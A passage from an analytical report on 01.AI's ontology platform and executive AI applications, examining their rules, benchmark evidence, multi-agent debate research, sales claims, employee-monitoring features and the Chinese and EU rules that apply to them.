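| Staff reservation | Delivery team's planning system | Nothing for this deal |

The objects reveal little until links connect them:

- Chen **decides on** the deal.
- Liu **attended** all three meetings.
- Each meeting **concerns** the deal.
- Each delivery term **comes from** one meeting and **applies to** the deal.
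- A staff reservation, if there were one, would **belong to** the deal.

Four rules then run over the objects and links:

1. Raise an alert if a deal is in negotiation and the person who decides on it has attended none of its meetings.
2. Raise an alert if a deal has more than one delivery term for the same goods and nobody has marked one as agreed.
3. Raise an alert if signing is due within 45 days and the deal has no staff reservation.
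4. Raise an alert if a deal in negotiation has no link to a decision-maker.

In logical notation, the first rule for a deal d and a person p is

stage(d) = negotiation ∧ decides(p, d) ∧ ¬∃m [concerns(m, d) ∧ attended(p, m)] → alert.

The software starts at the deal and follows one link to Chen and three more to the meetings. It reads the attendance lists and finds Liu's name each time but never Chen's. This step needs no language model. The model extracted names and delivery terms from the minutes earlier.

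The first three rules raise alerts. The fourth does not, because the CRM identifies Chen as the decision-maker, but it may be the most useful. If the link to Chen were missing, the first rule would have nobody to check and would raise no alert, so without the fourth rule a badly documented deal would look healthier than a well documented one.

All the alerts need careful wording. The first rule treats a missing record as a missing event, but Chen may have discussed the deal with the seller's chief executive over dinner. The alert should therefore say "no recorded attendance" rather than "Chen is not interested", which is a guess. Delivery terms change during a normal negotiation, so 16 weeks may be only the latest offer. The delivery team may have reserved people under a project code that nobody linked to the deal.

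The alerts also don't replace the 80% with a better estimate. CRMs commonly assign a default probability to each stage, so the figure may mean only that a salesperson moved the deal to "negotiation". To correct it, the company needs data from its own past deals. For example, suppose the true starting chance was 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the decision-maker was absent at this stage in 10% of the deals the company won and 50% of those it lost. Chen's absence would then multiply the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2. The new odds would be 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44%.

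The company cannot repeat this for the other two alerts, because warning signs tend to occur together and doing so would count the same problem twice. The missing delivery staff may also have little effect on whether Chen signs, but they affect whether the machines arrive on time and whether the buyer pays. A single "health score" for the deal would not distinguish between these risks.

After an alert, an agent could take permitted actions, such as drafting an invitation to Chen, asking the sales lead to settle on one delivery term, and asking the head of delivery to reserve a team. 01.AI's sales page describes human confirmation, permission control and logs for actions like these. Confirmation matters most for anything sent to the customer, because the agent could otherwise give them a fourth delivery date.

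### What other data tools would show

Companies already own software that reads their data. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and many products now use a model to translate plain-language questions into SQL. Here is how the usual tools would interpret the same deal.

| Tool | What it provides | Result for the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Database schema | Names of tables and columns, data types, and some connections between tables | A column for probability that accepts a number |
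| Dashboard | Figures that someone chose in advance | RMB 12 million in the forecast, at 80% |
| Document retrieval | Passages that resemble the question | Probably the three delivery terms, if someone asks about delivery |
| Questions translated into SQL | An answer computed from tables | The number of meetings Chen attended, if attendance is in a table and someone asks |
| Ontology with rules and current data | Shared definitions, links across systems, and checks that run unprompted | Three alerts with their sources |

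Retrieval is weak here because it can only find passages that exist, and no document contains the sentence "Chen did not attend". To establish an absence, the software needs complete lists of the meetings and of the attendees at each.

01.AI separates data tools more sharply than a buyer should. In its press text, the company assigns the question "what happened" to dashboards, "what is this metric" to chat tools for data, and finding relevant documents to retrieval. In practice, many dashboards can send alerts, and an agent can combine retrieval with SQL. Once the data is connected, a good database engineer could write the four rules in SQL in an afternoon.

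The ontology is worth building when there are hundreds of rules and several applications. If each team defines "decision-maker" in its own query, the definitions come to differ. Barrasa makes the same argument about agents that each have a private copy of the company's definitions. With an ontology, the company corrects a definition once. A company with only a dozen important questions may be better off with the engineer.

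### What tests on company data have found

The best-known evidence for ontologies is now mostly of historical interest. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs on Large Language Model's Accuracy for Question Answering on Enterprise SQL Databases*, published in 2023 by Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, then at the data-catalogue company data.world, tested GPT-4 on questions about an insurance database. GPT-4 answered 16.7% correctly when it wrote SQL from the schema and 54.2% when it queried the same data through a knowledge graph, a network of objects and links described by an ontology. On questions that needed five or more tables, it got none right with SQL and more than a third with the graph.

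Part of that gain probably came from clearer names and descriptions, which the engineers could have added to the database without building a graph. data.world also sold knowledge-graph software. Still, in a 2024 follow-up, Allemang and Sequeda used an ontology to do something that better column names cannot. Their software checked each query against the ontology's rules and sent faulty ones back to the model for repair. Accuracy rose to 72%, and 20% of the answers were wrong. The other 8% were "I don't know", which is more useful to a chief executive than a wrong answer.

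Models then became much better at SQL. In 2024, Lei and colleagues released *Spider 2.0*, a set of 632 tasks based on real business use of databases that often had more than 1,000 columns. Their agent, using OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the tasks. By early 2026, the best specialised systems scored above 90% on the version of the test that runs on Snowflake, a cloud database. The original 21% is no longer good evidence that models can't handle large databases.

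But the 90% is hard to interpret. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin et al., 2026) reports that experts found errors in more than 60% of the examples they checked from the Snowflake version, and in more than half of a sample from BIRD, another popular test. A system that scores over 90% against a faulty answer key has partly learned to match the key's errors. The leaderboards do show that strong agents can navigate a large, unfamiliar database and write complicated queries that run.

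Results from inside a company were more modest. In *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025), Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn described a chatbot that more than 300 employees used each week. They built a knowledge graph from database descriptions, past queries, internal wikis and code, which the chatbot searched before writing SQL. Expert reviewers judged 53% of its answers correct or close to correct on an internal test. LinkedIn has far more engineers than most of 01.AI's clients, so the figure is a reason to be cautious about leaderboard scores, although newer models would surely do better.

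*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, 2025) tested agents on CRM data, the kind in the deal example, using sales, service and pricing tasks in a simulated company. The leading agents completed about 58% of the tasks that came in a single message, and about 35% when they had to ask for missing information over several turns. Those models are more than a year old, so the scores are almost certainly out of date. The gap between the scores is more interesting, because managers rarely put everything the software needs into one question.

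Business-software companies are building their own ontology products. Yonyou (2026), a Chinese supplier of finance and management systems, released what it calls a Large Ontology Model in February. It promoted the model for combining data from many sources and supporting complex decisions. 01.AI's pitch is similar, and a press release is weak evidence for either company's claims.

Given this evidence, written definitions and links very probably help a model answer questions about a company, but how much they help the models of late 2026 is much less certain. A stronger model can read documentation, sample the data and correct its own queries, so it benefits less from an ontology that restates what is already in the database. Someone still has to record facts that aren't there, such as which customer is about to leave the approved list or that the finance director has the final word. Better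 models should make 01.AI's ontologies more useful if they mostly capture knowledge of that kind, but will make them unnecessary if they mostly relabel columns.

### How the description goes wrong

Duplicate identities are the most common failure. If the CRM lists one buyer under two names, a rule may find Chen's meetings under one and the deal under the other, and raise a false alert. Wrongly merging two customers is worse, because it attaches one customer's debts or secrets to the other. Ten thousand customer records form about 50 million possible pairs. Software that compared them all and wrongly matched one pair in 100,000 would produce about 500 bad merges. Real systems compare only plausible pairs, and people still have to review the doubtful ones.

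Stale records are harder to notice, because an old fact looks just like a new one. A salesperson may update the CRM only before the Friday review. If the connection to the delivery team's planning system fails on Monday, the third rule will raise alerts for every deal that gets staff on Tuesday. The "dynamic" part of Wance is only as current as its slowest important connection, so each fact needs a timestamp for its last update, and the software should report that a source has stopped responding before it reports anything based on that source.

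Permissions become complicated when software combines records. Suppose the delivery team has reserved nobody for a deal because its leader is about to resign, and the sales manager is allowed to see the deal but not the personnel file. An alert that explains the cause would reveal the resignation, even if the agent never displays the file. The safe rule is to show a person a combined fact only if they are allowed to see every source behind it. Applied strictly, this rule would also hide some warnings from the people who most need them, so the client has to decide which conclusions the software can show without giving the reasons.

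The software has to enforce permissions outside the model. In the Salesforce tests, agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality unless their instructions mentioned it, and adding such instructions often made them worse at the task. Software that inherits a company's existing permissions also inherits any old mistakes in them. If a misconfigured salary folder is open to half the company, an agent will find the salaries much faster than any employee would.

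Eventually the company will change and its ontology will be out of date. Lee says the ontology should capture events such as a vice-president's departure. If nobody reassigns that person's approvals, agents will send requests to someone who has left. Salesforce notes that the part of an ontology that connects business terms to databases has to change whenever a company alters its platforms or data models, or adds new data products. If the machine maker splits its delivery department in two and the third rule checks only the old half, some deals will trigger false alerts. A rule written the other way round could miss a real shortage.

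The platform therefore needs continuing upkeep. Lee told 钛媒体 that the map takes time to build and the navigation layer takes time to tune, while the operating system is relatively standard. He expects faster progress in highly digitised fields such as investment than in traditional manufacturing. Engineers at the client's site do much of the initial work. Afterwards, somebody has to be responsible for each definition, test the rules after a reorganisation and review disputed merges. A model can propose changes, and Alibaba Cloud already documents using language models to build ontologies, but people still have to decide who has authority over a contract.

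### What 01.AI has not published

*TrueNorth*, the product page for Wance, gives no accuracy figures. A technical buyer would want to know how often Wance extracts a wrong fact from a meeting or merges the wrong customers, how many of its alerts are false, and how many staff hours its upkeep takes.

When 钛媒体 asked Lee for a specific client with measurable gains from Wance, he described a very large investment firm that was pleased with the analysis of its cases and had used it for many deals in two fields. He gave no figures for faster decisions or better returns.

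No headline on the company's *News* page up to mid-November 2026 announces an accuracy test either. One reports that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan put TrueNorth on a top-ten list of AI agents with commercial potential. The headline below it is about Frost & Sullivan joining 01.AI and two other organisations to train on-site engineers. The list comes from a business partner and concerns commercial potential, so it is little evidence of whether the software gets its facts right.

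A client could test Wance without waiting for 01.AI. It could take 100 deals that closed or collapsed last year, restore the records as they stood two months before each outcome, and have Wance flag the deals that went wrong, with sources. It would give the same task to the same base model, with read access to the same systems but no ontology, and to a handful of SQL rules written by its own engineer. If Wance did not clearly beat both, the client would be paying for an ontology it did not need.

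## The applications for chief executives, sales heads and investors

01.AI aims each of its three Wance-based applications at a person who is responsible for a business result and can give orders across departments. The press text of 7 July and the product pages *Boss AI*, *TopSales AI* and *Investor AI* describe them as follows.

| | Boss AI | Sales Champion AI | Investment Officer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
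| User | Chief executive | Head of sales, plus everyone working on a deal | Head of investment, finance chief or investment committee |
| Inputs | Meetings, messages, emails, project and sales records, accounts, code changes, support tickets | CRM entries, calls, proposals, quotes, contracts, delivery and payment records | Business plans, accounts, due-diligence reports, interviews, public records |
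| Output | Ranked risks with evidence, and a record of who promised what | A forecast, five deals that need attention, and next steps for each role | Valuations, suggested contract terms and papers for the committee |
| Decision left to people | Whether a risk is real and whom to press about it | Which deals to pursue and what to tell the customer | Whether to invest, at what price and on what terms |

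### Boss AI

Lee gives the example of asking Boss AI which risks he needs to know about from last week's management meetings, especially the meetings he missed. The software gathers signals from the records and links them through the ontology. It then ranks the risks by importance, reach and urgency, names the person responsible and attaches the evidence. Once the chief executive decides what to do, the software splits the decision into tasks and reminders. A "promise ledger" (承诺账本) lists the commitments managers made in meetings and tracks them until they are done.

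The ranking matters more than the summaries. Suppose 200 meetings a week produce 600 possible warnings and the chief executive reads ten. A false warning among the ten takes only a few minutes to check against the linked evidence. But a serious warning ranked eleventh never reaches the chief executive, so its evidence link doesn't help. A careful client would have someone read a random sample of the warnings that Boss AI left out.

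Boss AI is also supposed to learn how its user makes decisions, according to 智东西. This could make its advice more convenient but less useful. For example, if a chief executive habitually ignores complaints from the delivery team, software that learns from those choices will rank the complaints lower.

In its last step, Boss AI assesses how each action affected revenue, costs and cash. Although the ledger can show that a manager visited an unhappy customer, it can't show that the customer would have left without the visit.

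### Sales Champion AI

Sales Champion AI keeps one record for each deal, and AI agents work from it alongside sales, delivery, finance and legal staff. One agent researches the customer, a second drafts the solution, a third calculates the quote and a fourth estimates the customer's return on the purchase. The client keeps its existing CRM. The head of sales gets a daily page listing the five deals that most need intervention.

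A shared record prevents the usual disputes over whose spreadsheet is right, but it also spreads mistakes. If the budget in the record is wrong, the solution, the quote and the estimated return will all be wrong in the same direction, and they will seem more reliable because they agree.

The software also learns from why deals were won, lost, delayed or abandoned. But when a low score leads the sales team to drop a deal, nobody finds out whether the customer would have signed, so the score never gets corrected. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject. The usual remedy is to pursue a few low-scoring deals, chosen at random, to see whether the customers sign.

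According to the press text, Sales Champion AI distils more than 20 years of 01.AI's business practice in China and abroad. 01.AI was three years old at the time, so the phrase presumably refers to its staff's earlier careers. The company does not explain how that experience got into the software.

### Investment Officer AI

The third application imitates an investment committee. It first compares the business plan, the due-diligence report and outside data to find conflicting facts. Specialist agents then examine the target's market, industry, product, technology, finances, legal position and risks. A dissenting agent (唱反调, literally "singing the opposite tune") challenges the revenue assumptions, costs, valuation and exit plan, and a chair agent combines all their findings into a recommendation.

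More practically, the software then turns risks into conditions for closing the deal and clauses that protect the investor. After the investment, it works backwards from the desired return to what the company has to achieve. For example, suppose a fund pays RMB 100 million for 20% of a company, valuing it at RMB 500 million, and wants to triple its money in five years. Ignoring dilution, the company must then be worth RMB 1.5 billion. If buyers pay five times revenue, it needs revenue of RMB 300 million. If its revenue is RMB 60 million now, it must grow by about 38% a year. A spreadsheet can do this calculation just as well, but the software could repeat it each time new accounts arrive.

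According to the press text, the application has brought its first users "considerable returns". That is hard to believe in any ordinary sense, because venture investments usually take years to pay out and 01.AI announced the product that same day. Company publicity carried by 财经网 on 30 October was more modest, saying that large manufacturers and leading Chinese investment firms were using and validating the products.

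Testing the software on old deals can be misleading because the base model's training data may include what happened to the companies. The model can then appear to predict a failure that was already in its training data. Only deals made after that data ends allow a reliable test, and their outcomes won't be known for years.

### Do several agents beat one?

A committee of agents can be more accurate than a single agent if its members err independently. For example, if three such agents each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). But agents that run on the same base model tend to make the same mistakes. If they always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent, although the client pays for three.

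Recent experiments cast doubt on the value of debate itself. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. Debate used more computing power but often failed to beat a single model that reasoned step by step, or one that answered several times and took the most common answer. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that most of the apparent gain from debate came from voting on the agents' answers. They explain this with a mathematical model in which agents persuade each other out of correct answers as well as wrong ones, so exchanging arguments doesn't raise their expected chance of being right without some outside correction.

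There is better evidence for dividing the work among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a test of financial analysis, teams with a coordinating agent scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent.

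Investment Officer AI does both kinds of work. Having separate agents read the accounts, the contracts and the market reports probably helps. The dissenting agent is a weaker selling point, because an agent told to object will object to good deals as well as bad ones. Its objections become informative only if the client tracks which ones prove correct. Zhang and colleagues also found that mixing different models improved debate. 01.AI could easily do this, since it already works with three model families, but it does not say whether it does.

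In *Generative AI-powered venture screening* (2026), one language-model agent sorted 61,814 young companies into categories. It worked 537 times faster than a human analyst and produced groups of similar quality. These results are a good reason to automate the sorting, but they don't show that the agent can predict which companies will succeed. Neither this study nor the experiments above measured investment returns.

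A client could settle much of this cheaply by giving a single agent the same documents and computing budget as the committee and asking it to list the strongest objections. The committee isn't worth paying extra for if experienced investors can't tell its memo from the single agent's.

### The fivefold increase in orders

The best-known figures for the applications come from 01.AI's own sales. The company says that the value of its orders grew fivefold and its conversion of leads into contracts doubled after it began using the applications. The press text attributes these gains to all three applications in one passage and to Sales Champion AI alone in a later one. IT168 published nearly the same text marked as original reporting, so its version does not independently confirm the figures. The company gives no starting values, number of deals or exact period.

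Order value is the number of leads times the conversion rate times the average contract value. If conversion doubled and order value rose fivefold, the other two factors together must have grown 2.5 times, which better conversion can't explain.

Lee had already offered a different explanation. Two weeks before the launch, 虎嗅 asked him what had changed most as the company raised its order target from RMB 500 million to RMB 1.5 billion. He said 01.AI had found ways to win large contracts in China and abroad, and cited projects with local governments in Wuhan and Neijiang. He did not mention the sales software in that answer.

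He contrasted agents that sell for a few hundred thousand yuan with top-executive projects on the scale of ten million. A company that replaced 20 contracts at RMB 500,000 with five at RMB 10 million would increase its orders fivefold, from RMB 10 million to RMB 50 million, with fewer customers and no new software.

The conversion rate can also easily rise without any increase in sales. If a sales team wins 20 contracts from 200 leads, its rate is 10%. If it stops counting the 100 weakest leads and still wins 20 contracts, the rate doubles to 20%. Sales Champion AI is designed to identify weak leads, so this could well have happened. Dropping those leads may save staff time, but that is a different benefit from winning more business.

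A before-and-after figure can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes, and at 01.AI the product, the price, the customers and the amount of time Lee spent visiting them had all changed. The seller also chose which figures to publish. The tools may have helped, but the figures give almost no indication of how much.

A large client could test the software better by assigning new leads at random, half to teams that use it and half to teams that don't. To detect a rise in conversion from 10% to 20% with the usual statistical safeguards, it would need about 200 leads in each group. 01.AI may have too few leads for that, but a large insurer or machine maker has plenty.

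### A formula without units

At the launch, 01.AI's head of product, Yao Can, summed up the case for the applications as

financial improvement = execution efficiency × decision quality.

Yao explained the formula by saying that a company going in the wrong direction loses more the faster it runs. That is sensible advice, and it explains why 01.AI wants to sell to chief executives rather than automate customer service. But the formula doesn't work, because 01.AI gives no unit or way of measuring either term. Yao's explanation also requires decision quality to be negative sometimes, and 01.AI doesn't define where zero is. The formula also leaves out demand, competitors, luck and the cost of the software.

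Both terms could be measured more narrowly. Execution efficiency might be the hours needed to prepare a quote. One standard measure for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the deal closes and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a deal with an 80% forecast falls through, the score is 0.8² = 0.64, while a 44% forecast would have scored about 0.19. Average scores over a few hundred deals would show whether Sales Champion AI forecasts better than the sales staff, but not whether better forecasts raised profits.

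### Company use of AI and company earnings

Lee said at the launch that when chief executives tell him how many agents they have built, he asks what the agents have done for their financial results, and they usually say nothing. He calls such efforts "AI theater" (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Why Kai-Fu Lee thinks companies need an AI boss*).

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that supports Lee's complaint. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and only 37% attributed any of their company's earnings before interest and tax (EBIT) to AI, about the same as a year earlier. Only 6% were "high performers", meaning that they attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its impact significant. However, 80% said AI had made them more productive, and half said it helped them make better decisions.

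01.AI's October publicity cites the 6% as the share of companies where AI affected EBIT by more than 5%. It omits the second condition, so the share that meets the EBIT condition alone may be higher. It also omits the 37%, which makes the market look bleaker than McKinsey found.

Other surveys have had similar results. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and more than 80% reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. In the accounting firm PwC's January 2026 survey of chief executives, 56% had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12% had seen both. The tools have improved quickly, so these answers probably understate what the newest tools can do.

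Some results of the McKinsey survey support 01.AI's approach. High performers were twice as likely as others to say that their senior leaders were committed to AI projects. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. They were also more likely to have a semantic layer or knowledge graph, which is close to what 01.AI calls an ontology. But the group contained only 92 people, who estimated AI's effect themselves, and McKinsey sells advice on these changes. Well-run companies also tend to have committed leaders and good data whatever they buy.

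Randomised evidence on AI advice to managers is scarce. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4 and compared them with owners who had none. On average, revenue and profits did not change. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did about 8% worse, partly because they asked about harder problems. These results come from an older model and small businesses, so they may not apply to multinationals, but they are a reason not to assume that good-sounding advice improves every user's results.

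### Watching the staff

Lee uses his own version of Boss AI, which he calls Kaifu AI (开复AI). He told 虎嗅 that it reads meetings, analyses the organisation, identifies key people and warns which of them may leave. The company's English pages are vaguer. The Boss AI page lists "people risks" among the things the product detects, and *AI Native* promises to make "talent observable".

There is a reasonable case for such warnings, because a project may lose months if the only engineer who understands a customer's system resigns. A manager who knew earlier could have adjusted the engineer's pay or workload. Lee argues that a very good assistant used to do this job, but no assistant can attend every meeting. Human-resources software firms make a similar pitch. Teamflect's *Predictive AI Identifies At-Risk Employees, Empowering Managers with Proactive Strategies* (2025) lists missed check-ins, slow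 replies and silence in team meetings as early signs.

An employee with a sick child might show the same signs. Even fairly accurate software would raise many false alarms, because most people stay. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees will leave this year, and the software flags 80 of them along with 10% of the other 900. Of the 170 people flagged, 90 were not planning to leave. A manager who quietly stops giving those 90 important work may cause the resignations the software predicted.

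In SpyTalk's *My Troubling Introduction to China's All-Powerful "Boss AI"*, Michael Isikoff (2026) describes Lee's pitch in Beijing for software that would tape every meeting and search every email to find malcontents and underperformers. When Isikoff told Lee that this had a "creepy Orwellian vibe", Lee smiled and replied, "Welcome to China." Some company managers in the group defended the idea, arguing that American firms already own their employees' emails and want to know who is performing badly. Isikoff answered that the technology makes the difference. He has a point, because a company has far more power over its staff when software can read all the emails it owns than when there are too many to read.

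Monitoring may not even improve the work. Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined results from 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring raised performance, but found that it increased stress. Most of that research predates language models. Boss AI's value also depends on candid records. Lee says that companies no longer need middle managers who only pass on information. Managers who know this, and know that the software monitors their conversations, have good reason to discuss bad news where it won't be recorded.

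### Chinese and European rules

This kind of software caused a public outcry in China in February 2022, when screenshots spread online of a product from the security company Sangfor. The product flagged employees likely to resign, using their visits to job sites, the CVs they sent and keywords in their chats. Sangfor then removed the product's page.

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets an employer process staff data without consent where this is necessary for personnel management under lawfully made workplace rules or a collective contract. The Labour Contract Law requires employers to discuss rules that affect employees' vital interests with staff or their representatives, and to publish those rules. Employers generally need separate consent to process sensitive data, such as voiceprints and health details. An employer that uses automated decisions must assess the risks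 beforehand. Employees can demand an explanation, and can refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if software alone made it. The grounds for dismissal listed in the Labour Contract Law do not include a prediction that someone will resign.

The European rules are stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis and a specific purpose for processing personal data, and to use no more of it than necessary. Employees' consent is rarely a sufficient basis, because they can't freely refuse their employer. In 2020 Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million over notes that managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The managers had used the notes in decisions about those employees' jobs. They typed up the conversations by hand, but software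 that transcribes every meeting would collect the same details unintentionally.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for the software itself. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data such as the voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. Under this ban, Boss AI could still analyse a meeting's transcript but could not judge a speaker's mood from the recording. The Act also classifies as high-risk any system intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, which very probably includes one that issues warnings about named employees. Such a system needs technical documentation, logs and human oversight, and employers must inform staff before using it. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states have backed a delay to December 2027.

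A client with European staff would be wise to leave out the resignation warnings. Tracking projects, delivery dates and promises made in meetings covers most of what a chief executive needs from Boss AI, and it is easier to justify, provided that staff know about it and can correct the record.

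## The customers and how projects are sold and delivered

01.AI calls its sales method the top-executive project (一号位工程). The chief executive of a client company, or the leaders of a client city, personally sponsor the work instead of passing it to the IT department. At the July launch, Lee said there was no alternative to this method, according to 智东西's *零一万物掏出4款企业AI产品，订单暴增5倍，李开复：我们和Palantir不一样* (2026). He argues that only the person at the top can approve changes to how a company works, and that middle managers who distrust AI find it hard to refuse to use it once the boss does.

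Lee is right about authority, but the IT department knows which customer list is out of date and which system breaks at the end of the month. A project signed without that department will need its help a few weeks later. Selling this way also makes the project depend on one person staying in their job. Chinese cities change their mayors and party secretaries often, and a successor gains little from finishing a predecessor's AI project.

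### From the first meeting to the contract

Lee told 虎嗅 in June 2026 that he had met more than a hundred chief executives one to one in the past year, about half of them Chinese. He usually gives a talk, meets the people who approach him afterwards and pursues a few others himself. He said he could meet 30 in two days in Switzerland. That is about half an hour each if he works eight-hour days, which is enough to find out who is interested but not to identify a company's problems.

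Lee estimates that 10–15% of approaches end in a sale. He said management tools sell better than that, while many executives don't yet see why they would need pure consulting. Even so, consulting is often the first work 01.AI does for a customer. Its staff study the business and recommend where to use AI, for a fee that Lee says is lower than McKinsey's. Then, unlike a traditional consultancy, they build what they recommended.

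Lee gave no price, and "below McKinsey's" covers a wide range of prices. This adviser also sells software, so it is unlikely to conclude that a client needs none. A client can address this by buying the advice under a separate contract, with the right to take the plan to another supplier.

Lee would rather avoid bidding. He told 虎嗅 that it is often too late by the time a client invites bids, and he complains that Chinese companies usually buy from the lowest bidder. Government clients can't always skip the bidding, though. Under China's procurement regulations, a supplier that drew up a government project's overall design or specifications can't compete for the rest of the project unless the purchaser is buying from a single source. A district that pays 01.AI to plan its AI system may therefore have to buy the system from another company.

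A bid close to the ceiling price can also rank first in a tender. 智东西's *9390万元！智谱拿下大模型大单* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a Shenzhen city company ranked Z.AI, the maker of GLM, first for a research-analysis system at RMB 93.9 million. That was about 0.05% below the ceiling price of RMB 93.95 million. One tender proves little about the market, but this one is an example of a documented government sale, with the buyer, the price, the date and the four parts of the system all public.

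Lee avoids agent jobs worth a few hundred thousand yuan because, he says, they save a client only a few assistants and lose the seller money. He puts top-executive projects in the tens of millions of yuan, but his figures are hard to reconcile with 虎嗅's report that 01.AI's contracts for 2026 had already reached RMB 1.5 billion. If 10–15% of a hundred executives sign, his meetings produce 10 to 15 contracts, worth RMB 100–750 million in total at RMB 10–50 million each. Reaching RMB 1.5 billion with at most 15 clients would require an average of at least RMB 100 million each, which is more than Z.AI's price in Shenzhen, a price 智东西 considered high for a project made up of software.

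A few very large contracts could explain the gap. 虎嗅's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026) describes 01.AI as pursuing deals of around RMB 100 million and warns that its orders are concentrated in a few government and corporate clients. Lee's team may also have signed clients he never met, or his percentage may cover many more approaches than the hundred meetings. If large contracts are the main explanation, losing two or three clients would sharply reduce the company's revenue for the year.

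### What the engineers do at the client's site

After advising a client, 01.AI sends in forward-deployed engineers, a role that Palantir made well known. They work at the client's site, watch how people do their jobs, and turn unwritten rules into rules that software can follow. Unlike ordinary consultants, they also write the software. A systems integrator's engineers do much the same work, so the role deserves a separate name only if what the engineers learn from one client improves the product for the next.

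01.AI's best-documented case is its work on chicken farms belonging to CP Group, a Thai agricultural conglomerate. Its engineers lived and ate with the farm workers for days, according to 实况网's *把百年农业经验交给 AI，正大集团和零一万物要让AI走进农业一线* (2026), an account written in the style of company publicity. They found that a worker spends three hours a day inspecting a single hen house, and that an experienced manager's way of controlling the amount of feed per kilogram of eggs may not work at another farm.

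In an office, the equivalent work is finding out which of two customer lists the finance team trusts, who can authorise access to it, and whether an agent gets its own login or uses a manager's. Each answer may need approval from a department that never asked for the project, which is where the chief executive's backing helps most.

In China Business Journal's *AI下场养鸡* (2026), Ning Ning, 01.AI's vice-president for international business and AI consulting, described the rest of the method in connection with the CP project. The engineers define a problem and record the current value of the measure they hope to improve. They then build the smallest useful system, try it at one site and extend it once it has worked there. Recording the starting value matters most to the buyer, because without it the two sides will argue a year later about whether anything improved.

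Wider use raises the problem of who is responsible for results. Under an ordinary software contract, the supplier's job ended when the client accepted the installed system, but an AI system keeps changing as new data arrives. Ning gives the example of an agent that improves one production figure while another gets worse. The supplier and the farm can then blame each other. Ning considers this problem, along with the time it takes to verify results, a greater obstacle than the technology.

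### Why the products suit only large organisations

Lee said at the launch that engineers have to set up the products on site before clients can use them. He also said the products are designed for large companies and are unsuitable for small and medium-sized ones.

The cost of the engineers explains most of this. 虎嗅's June commentary cites an industry estimate that 01.AI pays its 200-odd staff RMB 200–300 million a year, or roughly RMB 1 million each. Over 220 working days that is about RMB 4,500 a day, so four engineers working at a client's site for 60 days would cost about RMB 1.1 million. That is 11% of the price of a RMB 10 million contract, but on a RMB 500,000 contract 01.AI would lose about RMB 600,000.

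Larger clients also benefit more. The owner of a factory with 80 employees already knows which customer is unhappy and why, but the head of a group with 20 subsidiaries and four accounting systems doesn't. A 1% saving at a group that size can pay for a team of engineers for a year.

The rule isn't strict in practice. Ning told China Business Journal that most small and medium-sized clients still buy ordinary projects, so 01.AI evidently has some clients of that size. It may also reach them through its work with local governments, with a district providing a shared platform that no small company could afford alone.

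### The known customers

Local governments and CP are the only customers in this group that outsiders can identify. 01.AI's publicity includes no contract value for any of them.

| Client | What 01.AI provides | Stage | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neijiang, Sichuan province | A jointly built industrial base with a shared AI platform | Opened on 25 November 2026 | 01.AI, and city officials speaking about their plans |
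| Wuhan | An industrial base in Qiaokou district; Lee also mentions an agent platform and private deployment | In place by October 2026 | Lee and press reports |
| CP Group | Agents for egg farming, through a joint venture | Announced in June 2026, at an early stage | 01.AI, and CP's head in China speaking about its aims |
| A large manufacturer and leading Chinese investment firms | The executive applications | "Using and validating" in October 2026 | 01.AI |
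| An international energy group and a multinational insurer | Work by on-site engineers | "Accumulating practical experience" in October 2026 | 01.AI |
| A state-owned investment company, a logistics company and an electric-car maker | Unspecified; 01.AI presented them as case studies | Unspecified | 01.AI |

01.AI is the only source for the last three rows. Confidentiality is normal in this business, particularly when the software reads a chief executive's meetings, but an unnamed client can't contradict its supplier. The wording is also vague. Company publicity carried by 财经网 in October said 01.AI had "accumulated practical experience" at an insurer, which could mean that the insurer runs a system across ten countries or that it finished a three-month trial.

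A month later the company reported "substantive progress" with its partners on multilingual question answering for insurance and fault warnings for energy equipment. These partners may well be the insurer and the energy group. If so, the work sounds narrower and more useful than redesigning the whole company. A warning that a pump is about to fail is also much easier to check than a claim that decisions have improved.

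### Neijiang and Wuhan

01.AI worked with the high-tech zone in Neijiang, an industrial city between Chengdu and Chongqing, to build a digital-intelligence industry base. A local 01.AI subsidiary runs it. The fullest account is company publicity published by 财经网, *零一万物携手四川内江启用数智产业基地，推动区域产业AI转型* (2026).

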